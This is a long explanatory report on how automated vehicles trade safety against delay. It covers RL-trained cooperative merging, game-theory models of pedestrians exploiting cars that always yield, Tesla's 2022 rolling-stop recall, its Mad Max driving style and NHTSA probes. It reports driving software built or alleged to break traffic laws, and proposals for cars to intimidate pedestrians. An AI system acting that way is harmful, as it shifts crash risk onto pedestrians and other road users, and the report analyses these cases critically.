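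Gentle braking also requires long gaps, as in the RSS formula. A later paper, *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity* (Le Vine, Kong and colleagues, 2017), calculated that a motorway lane of automated cars at 70 miles per hour would carry only 132 vehicles an hour if passengers never experienced harder braking than on a high-speed train. Human drivers manage roughly 1,000 at about that speed before they begin to slow one another down. The cars could stop in a much shorter distance by braking harder, so most of that gap is there to keep the ride smooth. A company could recover much of the lost time without making a crash more likely, as long as its passengers accepted sharp braking in a rare emergency.

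### Making room on the motorway

Yan and colleagues have other automated vehicles help the cautious cars merge, without changing how the cautious cars drive. An automated vehicle on the motorway can open a gap beside the ramp by moving to the far lane or slowing down. The vehicles learned when to use these manoeuvres through reinforcement learning rather than being programmed to make them.

Near the merge, each automated vehicle chooses one of six actions every second. It can change lanes to the left or right, or aim for a speed of zero, one third, two thirds or all of the speed limit. The simulator takes care of the steering and braking. All the vehicles share this reward at each step:

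reward = η_b + η_a × (total travel time of the vehicles that got through in that step)

The two constants, which the researchers tuned, balance total flow against fairness. When η_a is positive, the policy receives a larger reward for letting out a car that has waited five minutes than for letting through one that has just arrived, which gives it an incentive not to leave cars stuck on the ramp.

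Training uses two neural networks. The first receives data on every vehicle on the map and estimates how well the traffic is likely to do from there. The second chooses each vehicle's actions using only what that vehicle could detect within 50 or 100 metres. Only the second network is needed on the road. The vehicles infer where others are going from turn signals and do not exchange messages. Training on 5,000 random traffic patterns took two to four hours on a desktop computer.

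With 80% of vehicles automated, the policy tripled ramp throughput, which implies about nine in ten vehicles got through. Automated vehicles already on the motorway took slightly longer. The cautious vehicles were still slower than vehicles with ordinary settings, but by much less than before.

The policy mostly recovers throughput that the caution had lost. When the automated vehicles used SUMO's ordinary settings, making room raised throughput at the same ramp only from 96.5% to 97.1%. The comparison therefore shows that cooperation can make up for overcaution, but it doesn't show that cautious, cooperating cars do better than cars that take normal gaps.

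The policy also needs many automated vehicles. Suppose the motorway lane beside the ramp carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every three seconds. If 80% of them are automated, a car on the ramp waits less than four seconds on average for one that can make room. If 5% are, the average wait is a minute, and about eight more vehicles join the queue in that time on a ramp with 500 vehicles an hour. Yan's tests with ordinary settings also showed a larger benefit with more automated vehicles. At 4,000 vehicles an hour, the average wait of vehicles that had not yet got through fell from 174 seconds to 139 with 80% automated vehicles, but only to 169 with 5%.

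A few automated vehicles can improve traffic more where four lanes narrow to one. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, making 5% of vehicles automated, also with ordinary settings, raised throughput there from 78% to 93%. Improving flow at a ramp is harder because merging vehicles meet a stream of traffic with priority, and the vehicle that needs to give way usually has a human driver.

Even with enough automated vehicles, some vehicles have to slow down so that others can merge. In the simulation every automated vehicle runs the same policy, but on a real motorway one company's car would have to delay its paying passenger to let a competitor's car in. Atkins similarly noted that carmakers design for their customers and are not responsible for how well the road network runs.

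### Whether making room is safe

Yan and colleagues say that their policy relieves congestion without compromising safety, but the simulation cannot test the safety claim. SUMO's low-level controls prevent collisions, so the study measures delay but not risk. In the simulation, a car with a target speed of zero on a motorway never gets hit from behind, because every driver following it is paying attention. The researchers suggest combining the policy with formal safety checks, such as a supervisor that enforces RSS, but those checks could block some of the manoeuvres that save time.

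A more recent merging study, *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026), does count collisions. It compares four ways for automated vehicles to cooperate at a busy ramp. In the method it proposes, a roadside unit sends the vehicles the density and speed of traffic on each stretch of road. The table gives the results with 60% automated vehicles.

| What the automated vehicles do | Average speed | Automated vehicles that crashed | Ramp vehicles that merged without stopping or crashing |
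|---|---|---|---|
| Only open gaps | 9.1 m/s | 0.07% | 59% |
| Only change lanes | 18.1 m/s | 2.1% | 90% |
| Both, using nearby information | 22.4 m/s | 6.2% | 83% |
| Both, with roadside information (Z-Merge) | 23.3 m/s | 2.7% | 93% |

Opening gaps was by far the safest method and also the slowest, because vehicles that slowed down to make room held up those behind them. The queue grew as the share of automated vehicles increased. Yan's policy most resembles the third method, which had the most crashes, since it uses both manoeuvres and has no roadside information. This doesn't prove that Yan's policy would crash as often, because the training and traffic were different, but the results do undermine the idea that making room is safe simply because it is polite. None of the faster methods could be used on a real road as they are, since one automated vehicle in 38 crashes even with Ibork and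 colleagues' own method.

Better coordination can reduce both crashes and jams. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, tested driving systems on 46 simulated routes with merges, junctions and lane changes. For three of the systems, they compared two kinds of safety guard. One takes over each endangered car separately. The other, which they designed, runs on a roadside computer that receives the cars' plans by radio, decides which car goes first and stores that decision so that the order does not keep changing.

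| Safety guard | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
| Separate guard for each car | 61 | 40 |
| Roadside coordination | 20 | 8 |

The separate guards prevented most of the collisions but nearly tripled the deadlocks, because each car yielded without knowing that the others were doing the same. Overcautious vehicles on a ramp create the same problem on a larger scale. Coordination removed most of the deadlocks and two thirds of the remaining collisions, but some conflict between safety and delay remained. When cars are already too close for any other solution, the roadside computer orders all of them to stop. With one driving system, collisions fell from 133 to 6 while deadlocks rose from 1 to 5.

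### What accepting more risk would gain

The alternative to cooperation is for cautious cars to push in as human drivers do. Besides the problem of assigning responsibility for a crash, Yan and colleagues object that pushing in requires accurate forecasts of how other vehicles will move, which are hard to make. Their own policy needs forecasts too, but a wrong one usually does less harm, because if a motorway car makes room for a merging car that does not use the gap, the main loss is time.

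US law partly supports the objection about responsibility. Le Vine and colleagues explain that drivers must generally be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, and that courts usually presume the following driver negligent in a rear-end crash. People often ignore the first rule. On a congested Los Angeles motorway, drivers were too close to the car ahead 14% of the time, even assuming they could all react within a second and brake as hard as their cars allowed. If a company programmed its vehicles to follow that closely, its software would contain a record of the choice, and courts might be less sympathetic to the company than to a person who misjudged a gap.

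Le Vine and colleagues also calculated how much road capacity would increase if automated cars took more risk. They assumed a lane of identical automated cars at 70 miles per hour, with no merging, and varied the chance that a car would hit the one ahead if the car ahead suddenly braked as hard as possible.

| Accepted chance of a crash if the car ahead brakes hard | Gap | Vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
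| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 s | 4,108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.62 s | 4,426 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.40 s | 6,153 |

Accepting a hundred times more risk raises capacity by only 8%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often cars brake this hard. In a large US study of everyday driving, they did so on roughly one journey in a thousand. At that frequency, moving from the first row to the second adds about one crash per ten million journeys. Leaving injuries aside, the exchange rate in the insurers' section would justify the change if it saved everyone a minute per journey and fewer than a quarter of those crashes were fatal. But the change saves time only on a full road, and capacity in the safest row is 71% higher than the 2,400 vehicles an hour that human drivers achieve at best.

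The calculation covers only differences in how well brakes work, not sensor errors or worn tyres. The result also depends on what the car must guard against. If the car ahead might be blocking the view of a stationary object, the gap has to be 2.44 seconds and capacity drops to 1,367 vehicles an hour, even at the same one-in-a-million risk. In that case, accepting a hundred times more risk adds only 2% to capacity.

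## The argument that a car which always yields will never get through a crowd

A cautious car on a ramp gets out sooner if other drivers make room for it, but pedestrians have less reason to make room if they know the car will always stop for them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who yields at crosswalks. In the model in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018), a car that can show what it will do only by its position must sometimes leave a small chance of a collision.

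Today, pedestrians usually wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because a few drivers are drunk or not looking and a pedestrian has far more to lose. Many drivers also fail to stop. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) reports that at junctions without signals, drivers yielded 51% of the time to groups of more than two and 54% of the time to people with pushchairs or small children. An automated car that is never drunk or distracted removes pedestrians' doubt about whether it will stop. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball expects pedestrians in dense city centres to cross at will, cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane, and automated cars to cut in front of one another.

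The argument applies only where the car has room to stop. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 17 metres to stop, so nobody can safely step out ten metres in front of it. At 18 km/h it needs three metres, so the problem arises mostly in slow traffic in busy places.

The formula for a car waiting at a side road also gives a rough estimate of how long a car would wait for a crowd. Suppose people arrive at random and cross without regard for the car, which needs five clear seconds to pass. The last column shows the combined delay if they let the car through instead.

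| People crossing per minute | Car's average wait if it always yields | Combined delay to people if they let it through |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| 30 | 17 s | 6 s |
| 60 | 2 min 22 s | 13 s |
| 90 | 20 min | 19 s |

On most streets, then, "never" is an exaggeration. Outside a stadium after a match it is close to the truth.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crossing, the car and the pedestrian each choose whether to go or yield. Let the penalty be d for the time lost by yielding, C for a crash, and zero for going first.

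| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | Both lose d | Car loses d |
| **Car goes** | Pedestrian loses d | Both lose C |

If neither side chooses at random, the game has two stable outcomes, one in which the car goes first and one in which the pedestrian does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Suppose the car goes with probability p. A pedestrian who yields loses d, and one who goes loses p × C on average. These losses are equal when p = d/C, and the same reasoning gives the pedestrian's probability of going.

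If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a wait, each side goes one time in 1,000. The chance of a crash is then one in a million, but 99.8% of the time both sides hesitate, like Olson's pedestrian and the waiting car. Each side loses d on average, which is what the car would lose by always yielding. In a single encounter, then, the car gains nothing by being willing to risk a crash, and the pedestrian usually has to wait too. Any benefit would have to come later, from people learning not to step out.

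A convention about who goes first avoids both the crashes and the hesitation. One side waits while the other goes, so the total loss is d instead of 2d. If they take turns, each loses half of d on average. Traffic lights and priority signs are formal conventions, but others are informal. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome who cross calmly because they know how local drivers behave, while tourists hesitate and dash through the same traffic.

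Fox's result depends on leaving such conventions out. Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the method discards, where possible, the equilibria that treat the two sides differently. Millard-Ball's model instead uses local social norms to choose among those equilibria. A car and a pedestrian at a marked crossing do not have to gamble the way two identical strangers with no signals or rules might.

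Unlike a rule that pedestrians go first, a rule that the car goes first has to be enforced against pedestrians, because those who know the car will stop anyway lose nothing by stepping out. The deterrent can be a fine rather than the risk of a crash. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) adds a punishment to the pedestrian's calculation, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a pedestrian's time is worth $20 an hour, avoiding a ten-second wait is worth less than six cents. A $50 fine that police impose on one offender in 500 costs ten cents on average, which would be enough to deter someone who calculated this way.

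### Several chances to slow down

A real encounter lasts several seconds, so Fox and colleagues model it as a series of games called Sequential Chicken. They divide each side's path to the meeting point into squares. On every turn, both sides choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast).

If only one slows down, the other passes first and the game ends. If both make the same choice, they remain on course to collide and play another turn, now closer together. The researchers solve the game by working backwards from the crash. Each earlier turn is an ordinary game of chicken whose payoffs are the expected results of the positions it could lead to.

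Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explain that the car and the pedestrian each become more likely to slow down as they approach each other, with the probability rising towards one half. At exactly one half, they would have an even chance of making the same choice and staying tied for another turn, so the chance of the tie lasting ten turns would be about 1 in 1,000. The chance of a collision shrinks with each further turn but never reaches zero.

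This is partly because the model doesn't allow anyone to stop completely, steer away or signal. Soni and Fox also point out that if both sides knew each other's exact position and speed, one would always be slightly closer and should go first. The gamble arises because each side perceives the other imperfectly. Fox and colleagues themselves suggested adding signals to reduce the chance of a crash.

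When the two sides are unequal, the stronger one yields less often and so passes first more often. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, observe that this can make it rational to buy a heavy SUV, at least until everyone else has one. They suggest taxes to discourage such purchases. Software that used a car's weight to yield less often would raise a similar objection.

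A small deliberate threat might also fail to deter pedestrians. By the exchange rate in the insurers' section, a life is worth 700,000 hours of travel time, so a pedestrian who could save ten seconds should wait if the chance of being killed is above about 1 in 250 million. Probably no car's sensors and brakes are that reliable, so a fully informed pedestrian may already have reason to wait. People who step out presumably treat the remaining risk as zero, and adding another risk of the same size would hardly change their minds. A threat they would notice would have to be much larger and would kill people.

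### Penalties milder than a crash

Camara and Fox reject deliberate crashes as unethical. They warn that if programmers chose to allow collisions, a resulting death might count as premeditated killing. They propose replacing the rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one, and they favour having the car invade a pedestrian's personal space.

The argument starts with the case where a pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still stop. Suppose a car two metres wide approaches at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian needs 1.4 seconds to clear the car's path. In that time the car travels seven metres, but it can stop in three. When the car is between three and seven metres away, only the car can prevent a collision, and the pedestrian has to trust it to stop.

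A car could enter this zone to make people uncomfortable enough to let it pass. But they have good reason to be uncomfortable, because their safety now depends entirely on the car's sensors and brakes. So the milder penalty still reduces the safety margin, although the danger is much smaller at walking pace.

Other suggestions include sounding a horn, spraying water, and displaying on a screen pictures of people who block the car. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether the law allows deliberately inflicting even small penalties on the public. The Law Commission, which reviews British law, considered their model in its work on automated vehicles and also asked whether a car may edge through pedestrians.

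Signals can also help without punishing anyone. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that when an automated car stops, people may not be able to tell whether it is yielding to somebody. A car that clearly showed this, or showed when it was about to move, would save time for both sides.

### Whether people exploit cautious vehicles

Şahin and colleagues tested the central prediction in virtual reality. They asked 36 people to deliver pizza across a busy street, with extra points for speed in some rounds. A gap of about three seconds followed the first wave of traffic. The next vehicle was either automated or human-driven, and the participants knew that automated cars would always stop.

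When participants couldn't be sure a human driver would stop, they crossed in front of human-driven cars 26% of the time and automated ones 73% of the time. When human drivers also stopped on request, the figures were 72% and 71%, so the difference came from the risk rather than disrespect for machines. A police officer in the scene cut crossings from 38% to 16%, although the officer caught offenders only half the time.

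This is good evidence that people would use a guarantee if they believed it. It is weaker evidence of whether they will come to believe it on real streets, because the researchers gave them the guarantee in advance. The participants were also mostly young and were playing a game.

Experiments with games played for money suggest that some people treat machines worse than they treat humans. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), 69% of players yielded to a human in a game of chicken but only 56% yielded to an AI, even though they expected about the same cooperation from both. The worst outcome was earning no points, so the game is weak evidence of how people would act when they could be hit by a car. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments that also found people behaving more selfishly towards computerised players.

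The effect may depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how often players in the United States and Japan returned a favour. In the United States, 75% returned it to a human and 34% to an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. American players also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than Japanese players did. A company therefore can't assume that pedestrians in every city will respond to its cars the same way.

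Surveys of pedestrians have had similar results to the virtual-reality test. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations, and considered it less dangerous.

Soni and Fox ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, the pedestrians took unusually small steps, and a person on board could stop the vehicle at any moment. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, so the figure doesn't measure who would normally win.

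The pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that a collision was only as bad to them as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or trusted the person on board to stop the vehicle. Three participants forced emergency stops and later said they had done so to test that person.

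If anything, this result weakens the argument that a car must pose a real threat of collision to get through a crowd. People gave way to a slow vehicle that sometimes kept going, although they knew someone would stop it before it hit them. But the experiment didn't compare this vehicle with one that always yielded, so it doesn't show how much time the vehicle saved by sometimes keeping going.

Some recent evidence goes against this argument. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) used a trained model to generate dangerous encounters, and pedestrians in them yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones. This may be because people don't yet know how the cars will behave, in which case the caution could fade. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) found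 that pedestrians in similar generated encounters yielded more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was within five metres and moving faster than 2.5 m/s. Both results depend on how well the models copy real people.

There is less evidence from public streets. Camara and Fox cite a video study among their reasons for expecting people to take advantage of automated vehicles. But *Walking with Robots* reports that studies of robots in public repeatedly find people making room for them. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers in China complained that the car "keeps letting others go", and one said that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield to it. The complaints show that passengers notice the delay. Neither they nor the Waymo cut-in recordings in the first section establish that other people step out or push in because the car is automated.

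For a better test, researchers would observe the same streets for several years and count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at similar speeds and distances. They would also have to check how reliably the robotaxis stop, as testers have done with Waymo's cars at crosswalks.

### Streets that favour people on foot

Millard-Ball treats "pedestrian supremacy" as more than a problem to solve. Cities could protect car speeds by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and punishing jaywalkers. Or they could let pedestrians take over busy streets and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the district. Some passengers would then walk or cycle instead, because the car would no longer be faster.

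An urban planner writing for The Conversation would cycle on direct routes that now seem too dangerous, perhaps even with children, if cars reliably avoided cyclists. The planner's town has about 4,000 bicycle commuters, so these cars would often be slow. The planner concludes that cities can't have both safe, lively streets and efficient driverless cars. New rules for pedestrians and cyclists would cost less than separate roads, but they would restrict how people use public space.

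People who complain that a yielding car makes no progress are counting only its passengers' time. In the table above, when six people cross a minute, yielding delays one passenger about as long as not yielding would delay the people crossing. At 60 people a minute, the passenger loses over two minutes to save everyone else 13 seconds, so always yielding wastes time even if each person's time counts equally. A traffic light could fix that by making the crowd pause occasionally, and a city could close its most crowded streets to cars at busy hours.

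Allowing automated vehicles to intimidate pedestrians a little could also lead to more intimidation. After the Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, CityLab published a thought experiment about two rival robotaxi companies. One company's cars try to nose through when people are crossing, which gets passengers home a few seconds sooner. The other company lowers its safety setting from 10 to 9.7 to keep up, and competition gradually brings the setting down to 5.

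Competition might also discourage companies from making their cars threaten pedestrians. If pedestrians can't tell one company's cars from another's, a company that frightens them into giving way helps its rivals too, but it alone pays for the people its cars hit. However, a car that edges through a group immediately saves time, so companies would still have a reason to reduce their safety margins.

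## Tesla's rolling stops and selectable driving styles

Tesla has already given customers software designed to break a traffic rule. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so it steers and brakes while a person supervises and remains responsible. From October 2020, a test version called FSD Beta could roll through some all-way stops, where every driver has to stop. Tesla recalled the software in 53,822 cars in early 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA.

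### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists the conditions for a rolling stop:

1. The driver had chosen a setting that allowed it.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
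6. The car had a clear enough view on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla's engineers wrote rolling stops into software as a rule, so the company had to say when it thought they were safe, which human drivers rarely have to do. NHTSA could therefore judge a specific proposal with a speed cap and a list of exceptions. This makes the case an unusually clear test of whether a regulator will let software copy a human shortcut.

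The rule saved very little time. A car at 5.6 mph that stops, waits one second and returns to the same speed loses a little over two seconds compared with one that keeps rolling (assuming it brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s²). At the exchange rate in the insurers' section, that saving justifies about one death in 1.1 billion rolling stops. Under the fourth condition, the car rolled only when no relevant traffic was moving nearby, so the rule didn't help at busy four-way stops, where a hesitant car keeps losing its turn. Most of the benefit went to the people inside the car.

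The added risk may have been small too. At 5.6 mph, a car that reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes hard stops in just over a metre. The danger comes mainly from what the software misses. The Drive points out that the conditions depend on the car correctly identifying the all-way stop, the speed limits and everybody nearby. If it mistakes a two-way stop for an all-way stop, the crossing traffic has no stop sign. A full stop provides a safety margin against such mistakes because it adds about two seconds, in which a car crossing at 30 mph covers about 30 metres and may come into view.

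### The recall

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" with the rolling-stop function. He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths.

NHTSA replied that federal law prohibits manufacturers from selling defective vehicles. The only safety reason given in the recall report is that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla says it issued the recall "proactively", and the recall report calls the decision voluntary. But Tesla decided on the recall on 20 January 2022, the day after its second meeting with NHTSA, and its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, describes the function as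 a safety defect.

The recall report does not estimate how much the risk increased, and the lack of known crashes is not enough to determine it. Suppose each of the 53,822 cars made five rolling stops a day for 100 days, or about 27 million in all. Even with no crashes, the true rate could still be one crash in nine million stops. That rate would stay within the limit of one death in 1.1 billion only if fewer than one crash in about 120 were fatal. This is possible at such low speeds, but nobody has shown it.

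The recall shows more clearly what a US regulator will accept. The Drive notes that federal law does not govern rolling stops, while most states require drivers to stop completely. NHTSA could still use its power over defective vehicles. Tesla recalled the function despite its low speed, its clean record and the driver's consent, which the first condition required.

Tesla's cars still did not always stop after the company removed the rule. In February 2023, NHTSA pressed Tesla to recall all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that the software might not stop completely at some junctions and did not always follow speed limits.

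### From Chill to Mad Max

The rolling stop was a feature of some of Tesla's selectable driving styles. In *Tesla to Add New 'Hurry' Mode to FSD Driving Profiles*, Singh explains that Tesla introduced these styles in 2021. Before then, drivers could choose only the distance to the car ahead. According to Tesla's descriptions of the three original styles, quoted by InsideEVs, Chill kept a longer following distance and changed lanes for speed less often. Average kept a medium distance and might roll through stops. Assertive followed more closely, changed lanes more often, stayed in passing lanes and might also roll through stops.

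Because one menu setting controlled several behaviors, a driver who wanted prompter lane changes also got a shorter following distance, which reduces the safety margin, and rolling stops, which break the law.

Tesla later renamed Assertive as Hurry, and in October 2025 it added a faster style called Mad Max. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* includes an owner's post about receiving it on 16 October. The table describes the five current styles, combining descriptions from Tesla's owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* and the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025).

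| Style | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | That of the slower lanes | As few as possible |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to match traffic | No description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

Neither document gives a top speed or a following distance for any style. The release notes say only that a more assertive style has a higher maximum speed. A driver who switches from Standard to Mad Max therefore can't tell from either document whether the car will also follow others more closely, as it did in Assertive.

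Fast Company (2025) describes a video of a Tesla in Mad Max mode passing a 65 mph sign at 82 mph. Compared with driving at 65 mph, that would save less than two minutes over ten miles, while the fourth-power relation in the insurers' section implies about two and a half times the risk of a fatal crash. Fast Company also says that cars in Mad Max mode roll through stop signs. Tesla had said that later FSD Beta releases would not contain the rolling-stop function, so either something similar has returned or the current software sometimes fails to stop for another reason.

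Finding out which would be harder now than it was in 2022. Tesla's manual says the car uses neural networks to make decisions, and a trained network may not contain a list of conditions that an inspector can read. The manual also tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue through a junction, because its behaviour may appear inconsistent.

In January 2026, Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported that Sloth had become the default. It suggested that new users lose trust when the car exceeds the speed limit soon after they switch on FSD. Drivers can still change the style with the scroll button on the steering wheel, and the car saves their choice for the next trip.

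### The investigation of 2.9 million cars

On 7 October 2025, shortly before Mad Max appeared, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that 2,882,566 vehicles have the software. It counts 58 reports of violations, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

Most of the reports involve cars that entered junctions on red or moved into oncoming lanes. In six reported crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

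These reports are weak evidence about assertive driving. In some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped completely and then started moving while the light was still red. Some drivers complained that their car failed to detect or display the right signal. These problems look more like faulty perception than a decision to accept risk to save time, and a more cautious style might not have prevented them.

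NHTSA's reasoning is still relevant to the driving styles. The agency says that the driver remains responsible for obeying the law, but it is examining whether the software acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene. A faster style leaves the driver less time to intervene. If a driver needs two seconds to notice a problem and take over, the car travels 58 metres in that time at 65 mph and 73 metres at 82 mph.

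The agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports when it sent the company *Information Request ID PE25012-01* in December 2025. Tesla was slow to answer in full, and in January 2026 it told NHTSA that staff still had to read 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. The investigation was still open on 20 March, when the agency extended another deadline in *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

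NHTSA has dealt with Mad Max less formally. When drivers reported that the mode exceeded speed limits, the agency said it was asking Tesla for more information and that the human driver was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). In December, NHTSA declined to tell Fast Company how the inquiry was going.

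This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 recall. The rolling stop also had a responsible human behind the wheel, and it was limited to 5.6 mph at apparently empty junctions. One possible reason for the difference is that regulators see speed as the driver's decision, since drivers have long been able to set ordinary cruise control above the speed limit.

### Robotaxis in school zones

That reasoning does not work for a robotaxi, which has no driver to choose the speed. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petition covers about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency counted four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner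 supplied three videos.

NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared on 13 October. Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency has 120 days from receiving a petition to decide, which puts the deadline around 21 January 2027. If it grants the petition, it will open a defect investigation, which could end in a recall.

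Four incidents are too few to show how often the cars speed, and the reason isn't clear from the videos alone. The software may have missed a sign or a flashing light, or Tesla may have allowed it to exceed the limit to keep up with other traffic. The danger to a child is the same either way. In a 20 mph zone, a car that reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in eight metres if it is travelling at the limit, but needs 16 metres at 30 mph.

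### The driver's choice

The case for selectable styles starts with the choices people already make about how fast to drive and when to change lanes. Someone who supervises the software and is responsible for what it does has a reasonable claim to decide how it drives. They may also stop using the software if its style doesn't suit them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that unsuitable speed is a common reason for drivers to take over (*特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, 2026).

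Tesla has weakened this argument by removing the most precise choice drivers had, which was setting a maximum speed for FSD. Since version 14, they can select only a driving style. In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, in effect ruled out bringing the setting back and called it an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a bad solution to a common problem. Tesla instead wants the software to learn the occupants' preferences. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, by a columnist who uses FSD, also describes the loss of the setting.

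Software updates can also change how each style drives, so drivers may end up with a different style from the one they chose. 凤凰网 reports that some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. The driver still pays any fine. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and rejected the driver's excuse that the software was in control.

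Even a cautious driving style may not keep the car within the law. A Belgian road-safety group tested FSD around Brussels in 2026. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the car broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it drove through and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. According to Claims Journal, the group found that the software often misreads speed limits. If a car in Sloth reads a 30 km/h sign as 50, it can drive at 45 and still behave as the manual describes.

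Some drivers exceed the limit because everyone around them does, and argue that this is safer than holding up traffic. The argument has some merit. Suppose the next lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour at 75 mph, or 16 per mile. Every hour, 160 of them pass a Tesla doing 65, and any of those drivers might misjudge the pass or cut in too soon. At 75, the Tesla avoids all of these passes, but any crash it does have will be more severe.

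But the same calculation counts against Mad Max. A car doing 85 in that traffic overtakes 160 vehicles an hour, so it has as many encounters as the slow car, but at a higher speed. The argument for moving with traffic supports Standard, which adjusts to the flow, but not Mad Max, which is designed to be faster than Hurry. This argument also doesn't apply to a rolling stop at an empty junction, where there is no traffic to keep up with.

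Other road users have no say in the setting, and a cyclist crossing a junction can't tell whether the approaching Tesla is in Sloth or Mad Max. Human drivers impose the same kind of risk, but each decides separately and can respond to a near miss or a fine. With the rolling stop, one decision by Tesla could apply to every car whose driver had enabled it, and a mistake in the seven conditions would have recurred wherever the same circumstances arose. Tesla was more able than any individual driver to know about such a mistake, but the drivers would have received the tickets.

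A manufacturer can offer several driving styles that all obey the law. Sloth and Chill could differ in acceleration, lane choice and smoothness while both keeping to the speed limit. Customers who wanted to go faster could still press the accelerator, and the decision to speed would then clearly be their own.

### Crash data by style

Tesla does not appear to have published crash figures for each style, so nobody outside the company can say whether Mad Max is more dangerous than Standard, or by how much. The records of individual crashes don't provide that comparison either. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, was reportedly on, but found the federal records redacted.

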